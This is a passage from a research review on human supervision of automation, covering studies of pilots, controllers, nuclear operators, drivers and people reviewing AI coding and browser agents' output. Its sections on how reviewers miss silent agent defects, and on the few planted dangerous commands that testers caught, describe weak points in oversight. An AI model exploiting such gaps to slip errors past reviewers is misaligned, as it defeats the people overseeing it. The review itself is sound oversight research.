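Monica Tatasciore and colleagues (2021) compared the two jobs more directly in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* Participants in a simulated submarine had to track other vessels, classify them, mark the point at which each would come closest, and dive when necessary. One group worked without automation. A second received recommended classifications, which participants had to carry out themselves. For a third, the automation classified the vessels on its own. Late in the session the automation failed, recommending wrong classifications to the second group and making them for the third.

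People whose automation acted by itself were less likely to detect the failure than people who received recommendations. Their work suffered until they noticed it, and immediately after the failure they classified vessels less accurately than the group that had never had automation.

This is good evidence that the role itself matters. Both groups had the same task and met one failure at the same late stage, so neither the rarity of failures nor earlier experience of them can explain the difference. Participants who received recommendations had to do something about each vessel, which gave them a chance to notice a wrong classification, while the others had to check classifications on their own initiative.

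Recommendations lowered workload and improved classification, but participants who received them did worse on the tasks that remained manual than people without automation. Automation that acted by itself also lowered workload, and its users did no worse on the manual tasks. An organisation that looked only at routine performance would therefore probably choose automatic action, and would discover the disadvantage when the automation failed.

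In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) found a smaller effect with pilots. Twelve pilots flew a simulator while they watched lights and gauges and attacked targets on the ground. Under partial automation, the computer found each target and chose the weapon, but the pilot had to fire it. Under full automation, the computer also fired. Each arrangement lasted six minutes and included six targets, and the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target.

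The pilots steered more accurately under full automation, but responded to the lights and gauges about half a second faster under partial automation (3.28 seconds against 3.81). Neither response time differed significantly from their time without automation. Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control over firing, although he acknowledged that half a second is hard to weigh against better steering.

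The experiment provides weaker evidence about missed failures. Under full automation, only one of the 12 pilots failed to report the wrong weapon. But Hancock had told them beforehand that he would ask how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, so they had to keep count. That made supervision more like a series of judgments, each cued by the appearance of a target. One miss in 12 is also compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 38%. The low number of misses therefore doesn't contradict the submarine experiment, whose participants had more to attend to and had seen a longer run of correct automation.

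### Approval and veto

Aviation researchers use the term "management by consent" for automation that must wait for a person's approval, and "management by exception" for automation that goes ahead unless the person objects. These arrangements correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale.

Under management by consent, the automation acts only after a person agrees, which should make mistakes hard to overlook. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested this assumption in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions, known as clearances. Every descent contained a conflict, in which either the clearance contained instructions that could not all be followed or the cockpit automation was about to carry out a sensible clearance incorrectly.

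Pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did worst when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out the clearance, particularly when it would do more than they expected. Every descent in this experiment included a failure, so failures were not rare, and the pilots knew their aircraft. They struggled because they had to foresee what the automation would do after they approved, and the display gave them little help.

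*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains how this happens. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look at the indications that would confirm what they expect, so they can miss an extra action the automation takes elsewhere. For example, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits for the descent when a pilot selects a different landing runway. Pilots who don't expect the deletion have no reason to look for it. Pilots may also miss an error when they look in the right place. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing an error failed to see it among rows of similar numbers.

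A programmer can face the same problem when asked to approve the installation of a package. The request may be clear and accurate, but the screen may not show that the package would replace other software the shop needs, and that consequence should decide the answer.

Olson and Sarter did not test a veto arrangement, so their results cannot show whether it would have been worse. Heath Ruff and colleagues (2002) compared consent with veto in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve participants each supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They worked under manual control, management by consent and management by exception (the veto arrangement). The automation's advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95% of the time for others.

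Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under the other two arrangements. The effects on workload, trust and how aware people felt of the situation depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the advice. Ruff and colleagues' result agrees with the submarine experiment, but it is weak evidence about how often operators catch a wrong action, because only 12 people took part and some of them never saw the automation err.

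Requiring approval should stop more wrong actions than allowing a veto, unless operators approve proposals they haven't read. Suppose an operator gets to 80% of proposed actions in time and recognises 90% of the wrong ones they examine. Under a veto arrangement, the actions they don't reach go ahead, so they stop 72% of the wrong ones. If the automation has to wait for approval, the operator eventually examines everything and stops 90%, but a fifth of the work is late. If they clear that backlog by approving it unread, they again stop only 72%, and the work is still late.

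Someone with a veto must also choose when to use it, which someone answering a proposal does not have to do. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods asked controllers, pilots and dispatchers to work under the rules of a future system in which controllers would manage only exceptions. They describe a dilemma for controllers. If controllers intervene early, they have little evidence that the aircraft could not have resolved the problem without them, but if they wait for clear evidence, they may have too little time left to act.

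### Reviewing an agent's finished work

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), most research on AI oversight has been either theory or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Two sets of experiments from 2026 come closer to what people do with AI agents. In both, people mainly review finished work, so they know when to look but have to decide what to look at and for how long.

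In one such experiment, a coding-agent study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. The visible failures were hard to overlook because a failed check revealed each one, a comment explained it, and the programmers could not hand over the code until the check passed. The contrast shows how much a good warning can help, but not how much of that help comes from knowing that there is a problem and how much from knowing what the problem is.

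Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far the programmers got with each silent defect. The stages correspond roughly to the four steps introduced earlier:

| Stage | Defects that got this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defects | 71 | |
| Programmer made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
| Check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 54% |
| Programmer understood the evidence | 30 | 86% |
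| Programmer fixed the defect | 26 | 87% |

Programmers fixed the other two defects by less direct routes. By far the largest loss came at the second stage. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one job, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example did not reveal this, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

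Telling the programmers to check more would therefore probably have achieved little. They fixed more defects in the second half of the session, when they were no more likely to make an extra check (91% against 92%) but recognised 54% of the defects, up from 31%. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. How hard the defect was to spot mattered even more than skill, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the job, so the overall 39% depends partly on which defects the researchers chose.

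The programmers were usually confident even when they had missed a defect, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indication of whether they had caught it. Of the 16 who caught one defect and missed the other, ten felt they had been more thorough with the one they caught, and only one felt the reverse.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first came closest to supervision because participants ran three jobs at once and could watch, interrupt or take over. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result.

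One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six participants, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it, and only three of them noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside the state, which affected the price. Two participants found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

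In the third study, the researchers turned the job into a series of judgments. Twelve new participants each received eight finished answers, half of them wrong, and had to say whether each was correct. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves. For four of the answers, they used the agent's ordinary record of its steps. For the other four, they used a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made.

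Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display, which accounts for the entire gain. But when they accepted a wrong answer, the new display raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

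Participants in the second study said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A summary of the steps can give that impression, because it can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page. Participants judged 39% of wrong answers correctly when the display was a flowchart of the process, compared with 65% when it was a list of requirements and assumptions. The questions differed between the displays, so differences in difficulty may explain part of this gap.

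Reviewers who had to judge each answer caught 54% of the errors, while programmers who decided for themselves how much to check caught 39%. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of an explicit question, because the reviewers were checking answers that an agent had found on the web and the programmers were checking code. Anthropic's 1,053 testers were also asked an explicit question, but they caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They saw a single planted danger among many harmless requests, whereas half of the answers in the browser study were wrong and its reviewers knew that their job was to find errors. A prompt seems to help much less when the person answering has no reason to expect a problem.

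### How much of the difference is due to the role

The strongest evidence that the role has an effect comes from the submarine experiment, with some support from the drone experiment. Both kept the task constant and varied whether the person had to act before the automation did. People did better when they had to act. The required response probably helps more than the formal authority does. Olson and Sarter's pilots had full authority to refuse, but they could approve without finding out what the automation would do.

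Workload affects how large the disadvantage of monitoring is, and may determine whether there is one at all. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers were slower as monitors only in heavy traffic, and people in the gauge experiments missed failures mainly when they had other tasks. An experiment with a light workload may therefore show no difference between the roles, even if the difference would be large in a busy workplace. This is another reason to be careful with Hancock's nearly perfect detection rate.

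The effect of rarity is the least clear, because none of these experiments varied both the role and the failure rate with enough people to show whether monitoring gets worse faster than answering does as failures become rarer. One theoretical reason to expect this is that rare failures make people in both jobs need stronger evidence before they object, but make only supervisors look less often. The results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the gap might instead shrink, if people who answer hundreds of harmless requests stop reading them.

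Testing this would require four groups, one for each combination of task (approving each action or watching the automation) and failure rate (common or rare). Everyone would need the same display and the same competing work, and each person would contribute a single response to a final failure. By the calculation used earlier for detection rates near 40%, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between two groups takes about 93 people in each. Detecting whether the advantage of approval differs by 20 points between common and rare failures takes about twice as many per group, or nearly 750 people in all.

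## Measuring what supervisors know while they monitor

Most of the experiments described so far counted the failures that people caught. But two supervisors can miss the same failure for different reasons. One may have lost track of the system an hour earlier, while the other followed it closely but misread one gauge. Researchers measure situation awareness to tell such cases apart.

The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988 and divided it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose an automatic controller in a chemical plant keeps a 10,000-litre tank about 80% full by adjusting an outlet valve, and too much liquid begins to flow in. The controller keeps opening the valve further, so the tank stays about 80% full until the valve is fully open, and then the level starts to rise.

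- **Perception:** the operator sees that the tank holds 8,200 litres and that the valve is fully open.
- **Comprehension:** the operator understands that the controller has no room left to adjust and has been masking the extra inflow.
- **Projection:** the operator works out that the tank is gaining 150 litres a minute and will overflow in 12 minutes.

An operator who gets no further than perception can read out both figures correctly and still see no reason to act.

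Someone working the valve by hand would have noticed having to open it more and more, but the automation removed that clue. Researchers call it the out-of-the-loop problem when automation removes a person from active control and that person then takes over more slowly or less well. In her 2000 talk *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley attributed the problem to lost skills and lost situation awareness. She said awareness suffers because people monitor too little, automation changes the feedback they get, and they take in information passively instead of working with it.

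### Ways of measuring awareness

Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment that participants can't predict, blanks the displays and asks questions about the situation, then later checks the answers against the simulator's records. Kaber (2000), in *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, describes a version for airline pilots with about 45 questions to choose from, 20 on perception, 16 on comprehension and 9 on projection. A programmer supervising a coding agent might be asked which file the agent changed last, why, and which tests will now fail.

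SAGAT scores can misrepresent what an operator knows. If every question has four possible answers, a person who knows nothing will get about 25% right by guessing, so a score of 70% suggests real knowledge of about 60% of the items. SAGAT also tests memory, so an operator who checks a valve whenever it matters may not remember its position once the screen goes blank, and will then score badly despite controlling the plant well. The freezes also interrupt the work, and the questions can teach participants which displays the researchers care about.

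Random freezes are also unlikely to coincide with a rare failure. If a failure lasts ten seconds in a half-hour session, three random freezes have less than a 2% chance of catching it. SAGAT therefore mostly measures what people know during normal operation. That knowledge is useful to a supervisor who has to take over, but a supervisor can have it and still not notice that something has gone wrong.

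The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The operator signals that they are ready for a question, and the experimenter then times the answer. A fast, correct answer suggests that the operator either knew the answer or knew where to find it, so SPAM gives operators credit for knowing where to look, a skill that SAGAT can miss. But answering is an extra task, and busy operators may put it off until a quiet moment, when they know more. In a study of monitoring, a question such as "How far open is the outlet valve?" also prompts the operator to check a display they might have neglected.

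Without asking people questions, eye tracking records where they look and how often, which makes it the most direct measure of whether they looked in time. However, it can't show whether they took in what they looked at. In the superimposed-gauge experiment by Duley and colleagues, people missed failures directly in front of their eyes.

The simplest method is to ask people how aware they felt. Researchers can collect these self-ratings after the session, so they don't disturb the task, but people cannot easily rate how much they missed. Willems and Truitt's controllers, for example, did not notice that monitoring had made them less aware of the traffic. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis on this subject is titled *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*.

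Takeover performance matters most in practice. Researchers make the automation fail, then measure how long a person takes to regain control or how well the person does the job afterward. A slow takeover can come from poor awareness, but also from lack of practice or awkward controls. The operator with the filling tank might understand the situation fully and still not remember how to close the inlet by hand.

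### Route decisions after an expert system fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) measured both awareness and takeover in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants did a car navigation task, some of them with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. The experiment compared five levels of control: the participant decided alone, the system made recommendations, the system acted once the participant agreed, the system acted unless the participant vetoed its choice, or the system decided alone. Eventually the expert system failed and everyone had to decide unaided.

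People who had been using the expert system then took longer to decide, and low awareness was associated with slow decisions. Participants could still report the basic facts, so they had evidently been looking at the information, but they understood less of what it meant for their goals. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People can read a recommended route without relating the facts to each other, as they would have to if they worked out the route themselves.

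The task was closer to answering isolated proposals, although researchers often cite the result as evidence about supervision. Participants chose routes rather than watching a process run and deciding when to step in. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, call it a planning task, and trouble was measured by how long people took to decide. They report that the greatest loss occurred in the group whose expert system acted once the participant agreed.

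The experiment therefore suggests that people can fall out of the loop while answering one proposal at a time. The mechanism may well apply to supervisors too, since they do even less of the thinking. But the decision times don't measure how long a supervisor would take to notice a failure, so including them in a forecast of control-room takeover times would be a mistake.

### A task that keeps moving

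Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, used a task that changed continuously. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes drifting towards the centre of a screen before the boxes reached it. They earned points for each box eliminated and lost points for each one that got through. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so students needed a strategy. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, appear to describe the same experiment.

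The researchers split the job into four functions: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, that divided these functions between student and computer in different ways. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. The other two had no failures but included three SAGAT freezes each.

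When the automation was working, students dealt with more boxes if the computer helped carry out their choices, but the same kind of help could hinder them when the automation failed. Students recovered better at levels of automation where they had still been taking part in carrying out the task. They recovered worst at two levels where they lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were thinking about future boxes and paid too little attention to what was happening at the time.

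The awareness results were the opposite of those of Endsley and Kiris. Only comprehension differed reliably between the levels, and it was better when students did not have to select the strategy alone. Even students with full automation understood the state of the task better than students who did everything by hand. Kaber and Endsley say workload explains this, since students who had to monitor, plan and select had little time left to take in the boxes.

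One level, called automated decision making, produced both better comprehension and some of the worst recovery. Good awareness during normal operation was evidently not enough for a quick takeover. The experiment can't show why, because the researchers measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so they don't know what a student knew at the moment of a failure. There were also only sixty failure trials across ten levels, an average of six per level. And with three failures in ten minutes, students had good reason to expect the next one.

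### Where the freed attention goes

Automation can improve awareness when it takes over work that left people too little time to observe, but this depends on how they use the time they gain.

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews research on cars that only keep their speed and distance and cars that also steer. Compared with manual driving, both kinds of automation can improve drivers' awareness of their surroundings if drivers are motivated or instructed to look for objects around them, but awareness gets worse if they turn to other tasks. According to the review, other tasks are more tempting when the car steers itself, because the driver can look away from the road, while a driver who still has to steer must keep watching it.

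Awareness can also rise for one part of a system and fall for another. Suppose controlling a tank by hand takes 40 seconds of every minute and leaves 20 for the rest of the plant. After automation takes over the valve, the operator spends 10 seconds on the tank and 50 on the rest of the plant. In a SAGAT test with equal numbers of questions about each, the operator's score might fall from 90% to 60% on the tank and rise from 50% to 80% on the rest of the plant. The average would be 70% both times. A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that automation had made no difference, although the operator had become much less ready to take over the tank and more likely to spot a leak elsewhere.

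An experimenter's choice of tasks can determine where participants direct the attention that automation frees. Endsley and Kaber's students had only the boxes to deal with, so any attention the computer freed probably stayed on them. Participants in the gauge experiments had two other tasks and were told to concentrate on those. Neither arrangement shows what a supervisor will choose to do in the fourth hour of a quiet shift. Freed attention can also go unused, as it seems to have done among Bowden and colleagues' participants.

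### Checking a diagnosis without taking it in

Manzey and colleagues looked more closely at what people take in when they check a machine's advice. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students managed a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Whenever a fault occurred, they had to diagnose it, order the right repair and keep the affected subsystem stable for a minute during the repair. They also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click an icon when it appeared.

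One group of 14 students had no aid. A second group got a diagnosis from the aid, and a third got a diagnosis and a list of actions. For the fourth group, the aid also carried out the actions once the student approved them. The session had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups could use the aid in the middle three. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

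Until then, students with the aid had diagnosed nearly all the faults correctly. Those whose aid also carried out the repair accepted its diagnosis fastest, after about 21 seconds compared with 28 in the other two aided groups. But when the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. The rate in the three aided groups ranged from 36% to 50%, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

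The system's readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. Manzey and colleagues could therefore tell which readings each student had opened without guessing from eye movements. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see it was wrong. They had spent no longer than usual on each reading, whereas students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

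The second experiment tested whether such students had taken in the readings. Another 88 students used the most automated version of the aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped some of the evidence. The other five had opened all of it, but only one could report it correctly. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could report the evidence correctly.

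Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Three of the students remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. The wrong diagnosis would have led them to expect a normal flow, so their memories might have changed to fit the diagnosis after they accepted it. The questions came too late to rule this out. But the timing data from the first experiment make it more likely that they never noticed the conflict, because people who notice a contradiction usually stop to think about it.

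An alarm announced every fault in the study, so the students never had to discover one. The commission errors are therefore evidence about answering proposals, even though the study describes its task as supervisory control and the students did have other duties and a system that ran by itself. The errors suggest that a rule such as "open the underlying record before you approve" may get people to open the record without thinking about what it contains.

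### Practice and memory of failure

When the aid disappeared in the last block, students from all three aided groups diagnosed faults faster than they had at the start. Those who had carried out the repair steps themselves had also improved at keeping the oxygen level in range, while students whose aid had done this for them had become slightly worse at it. Because these students declined only at the part of the job they hadn't practised, the cause looks more like missing practice than missing awareness. This agrees with Endsley and Kaber's finding that recovery suffers when people no longer carry out the task themselves. The effect was small, but the researchers note that in real work such losses build up over months or years.

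The second experiment also measured how a failure affects later checking. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Of these 44 students, 2 accepted the critical wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen one before. In the longer sessions, an early failure sharply reduced trust. Trust then recovered slowly over the correct diagnoses that followed, but students did not check less. Those who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92%.

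This is better evidence for a lasting first-failure effect than the coding-agent study, where a single correct job seemed to undo the benefit. But it covers only about two hours of work, and an alarm reminded the students to check each time. A supervisor without alarms might return to old habits sooner.

### How outcomes vary with the degree of automation

Chance can strongly affect the results of a single experiment of this size, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They examined what happens as the degree of automation rises, meaning that the machine does more of the gathering and analysing of information and more of the choosing and carrying out of actions.

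Few of the studies reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation and by result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if every increase in automation raises the outcome and −1 if every increase lowers it. They treated conditions that did not differ significantly as tied.

| Outcome | Number of studies | Average tau as automation increases |
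|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The meta-analysis found that more automation generally improved results while the automation worked but worsened them when people suddenly had to manage without it. Johnson (2025) still cites it as showing clear trade-offs, including a loss of situation awareness.

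The evidence that awareness falls with more automation is too mixed to call "clear". Five studies found that it fell, four found no relation and two found that it rose. The average was barely significant in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.10. Endsley's two experiments are near opposite ends of the range, at −0.84 for the route-decision study with Kiris and +0.60 for the moving-boxes study with Kaber.

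The pooled studies also did not all measure the same thing. Onnasch and colleagues counted SAGAT scores as awareness, but they also counted omission and commission errors, on the grounds that people who make them have not realised that the automation is wrong. The 2012 life-support study contributed a tau of −0.71, although its first experiment, the only one that varied the degree of automation, asked no awareness questions. Its commission errors would produce exactly that value. Four conditions make six pairs. Unaided students did better than each of the three aided groups, which gives three pairs in the predicted direction, and the aided groups were tied with each other in the other three. Tau adjusts for ties, so

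$$\tau = \frac{-3}{\sqrt{6 \times (6-3)}} \approx -0.71$$

Such a figure reflects the difference between having an aid and not having one. It doesn't show that awareness gets worse as an aid does more, because the three aided groups did not differ in awareness.

The meta-analysis is best known for finding that performance after a breakdown seemed to worsen most when automation went from analysing information to recommending or choosing actions. Six studies crossed this boundary, but only two of them, both from Manzey's research group, measured performance after a breakdown. Their average tau was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay better prepared to take over. This is plausible and fits the submarine experiment, in which people noticed failures better when they had to act on recommendations themselves, but designers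 shouldn't treat the boundary as an established threshold.

Most participants in the 18 studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have tested operators in a nuclear plant simulator, doubt that researchers can use such results to predict performance in complex workplaces at all.

### Whether the concept explains errors

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that terms such as complacency and situation awareness often just relabel what they are meant to explain. Suppose an investigator says that an operator let a tank overflow because of a loss of situation awareness. If the overflow is the only evidence of that loss, the investigator has merely renamed the error. The explanation also cannot be disproved, because any overflow would confirm it. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to break such broad concepts down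 into more specific processes they can measure.

Endsley's 2000 talk named situation awareness as a major causal factor in 88% of the airline accidents associated with human error in a review covering 1989 to 1992. This claim is open to the same criticism, because people who classify accidents know how each one ended, and in hindsight nearly every crew was unaware of something important.

In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance by comparing what people believe with the true state of the system. Awareness and performance also don't always match. An operator may understand that a tank is about to overflow but choose the wrong remedy, or may be unaware of the problem and still prevent it by following a routine procedure. They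 added that the concept of awareness is useful because it points to particular remedies. For instance, poor awareness calls for better displays, whereas excessive workload calls for fewer tasks.

The reply to Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is convincing where researchers question people directly. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, students at one level of automation understood the task well but recovered badly, so "awareness" there was clearly not another word for performance. The same result counts against the simpler claim that better awareness brings better takeovers. The objection still applies to studies that infer awareness from errors, and so to part of the evidence in the 2014 meta-analysis.

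A stronger test would compare supervisors who have similar skill and use the same automation. Researchers would question them shortly before an unexpected failure, then check whether those who knew more were more likely to catch it. Another group would need to face the failure without being questioned first, because a question about a valve, for example, gives people a reason to look at it.

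## Professionals in realistic simulators

Most participants in the monitoring experiments so far were students, and many had used the automation for less than an hour. Trained operators might monitor better because they know their equipment and what its failures can cause, or worse because they have spent years with automation that nearly always worked. Realistic simulators let researchers test this without endangering anyone.

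### Airline pilots and their instruments

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in 1998. The pilots flew aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which screens replace most of the dials and computers help with tasks such as navigating and diagnosing faults. Each pilot flew alone in a simulator. Several times the automation made an error, for example by failing to carry out a change of altitude correctly. The displays showed each error, but no alarm sounded. The pilots missed 55% of these errors.

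The pilots also received a false warning of an engine fire while the engine's other instruments showed nothing wrong. All of them shut the engine down, although pilots said in a questionnaire that a warning message alone would not be enough to confirm a fire. When they described their decision afterwards, 67% remembered at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had not shown.

Both error rates are higher than those of the students in Skitka's flight task, who missed 41% of the silent events and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. The events were too different to show that pilots depend on automation more than students do. No comparison group flew without automation, so it is unclear how many of the silent errors pilots missed because of it. The fire warning was a single event, and shutting down an engine unnecessarily was much less dangerous than ignoring a real fire, since an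 airliner can usually fly on its remaining engines but a fire can destroy it.

Sensibly weighing the costs could explain the shutdowns, but not the false memories. Those memories resemble those of the life-support students who remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. When asked why they believed a warning, operators may therefore describe evidence they expected but never saw.

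Mosier and colleagues also tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would help, and found no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

### One missed conflict

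In a similar test in 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that flagged conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close to each other. The aid improved their performance when it worked reliably. In a further experiment with 20 controllers, it failed to flag one conflict. More controllers missed this conflict with the aid than without it, and those who missed it had looked at the radar less than those who caught it.

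The eye movements support the idea that an aid can draw attention away from the raw evidence, even among professionals. The difference in detection is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.14. With 20 people, even a large difference can be due to chance. For example, if seven controllers had missed the conflict only with the aid and two only without it, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.18. The controllers always worked with the unreliable aid last, though, when practice should have helped them detect the conflict.

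Some researchers cite this experiment as evidence of complacency among experienced controllers. But Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a slide presentation on automation in complex workplaces, list its effect on performance after a failure as zero. They follow the 2014 meta-analysis in treating non-significant differences as ties. This makes sense when combining many studies, but in a list of a few small ones, it can make weak evidence of harm look like evidence of no harm.

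### Looking without understanding

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator. The flight included several difficult situations involving the automation, and the researchers also tested how well the pilots understood it.

An autopilot has many modes, which determine how it flies the aircraft. In one mode the aircraft might climb at a fixed rate, and in another at a fixed speed. Pilots select some modes, and the system switches to others automatically. A short label on the display shows the current mode. A pilot who misses a change may expect the aircraft to level off when it will keep climbing.

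The pilots paid much more attention to basic information such as speed and altitude than to these labels. They often didn't check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic changes. Sometimes they looked at the label but didn't work out what it meant for the flight. Sarter and colleagues attributed the problem partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge and partly to displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see.

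The monitoring problem therefore remained with experienced participants in a familiar cockpit. But the pilots' attention to speed and altitude was reasonable, because those readings show what the aircraft is actually doing. A pilot who misses a mode change may still notice its effect on the altitude, though with less time to correct it.

Eye movements can also make operators seem less aware than they are. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that operators may know about things they haven't looked at directly. A pilot, for instance, may learn of a mode change from a colleague. The paper recommends other evidence, such as what operators report and how they use the controls.

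Jarvis (2017) notes in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* that most research has examined individual pilots while they were flying the aircraft, and very little has examined the crew as a whole or the second pilot, whose job is to monitor. A second pilot might catch what the first misses, but only if the two don't overlook the same things. For example, if each pilot independently misses half of the mode changes, the crew misses a quarter of them, but it could miss nearly half if both pilots look away at the same busy moments.

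Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found a particularly clear case of people looking but not acting. Their 106 participants were drivers rather than professional operators, but they drove real cars on a test track. The car steered and kept its distance very reliably, while the driver had to supervise. After about 30 minutes, the car in front left the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag ahead that the automation did not avoid.

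Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes. The exact share is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%), but even the low end is too high for the problem to be confined to a few unusual drivers.

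Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers also need to understand that they must act. A driver may see the stationary car but expect the automation to brake, and may realize too late that it won't. A camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road would classify such a driver as attentive.

### Nuclear operators with automated procedures

Studies of nuclear control rooms provide the main evidence against applying the student findings to professionals. In the 2014 meta-analysis, more automation improved routine performance but made failures harder to handle. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the effect with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the behaviour of the whole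 plant.

The data came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Eight crews of three operators worked with a computerised procedure system, which helps a crew follow the written steps for operating the plant. Each crew worked once by hand and once with each of three increasingly automated versions. The researchers randomly assigned four variants of the scenario to these conditions.

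Every scenario began with a routine test of the system that relieves excess pressure in the reactor. Over about 30 minutes, the crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the larger relief valves had also closed. One pilot valve failed, leaving its relief valve stuck open. The procedure system had sent the signal to close it, but could not continue while the valve stayed open. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate block valve.

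A new disturbance followed, such as a steam leak or the loss of a cooling pump. The plant needed the pressure relief system, and the stuck valve could cause a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system again. A crew that had not isolated the faulty valve therefore faced its effects repeatedly while dealing with other problems.

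More automation had no statistically significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The overall difference in awareness between the four conditions was of borderline significance (p = 0.05), but a test for a steady increase gave a stronger result (p = 0.01).

By contrast, as automation increased, the operators rated their cooperation with it as worse and reported more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop. These differences were statistically clearer than the overall difference in awareness.

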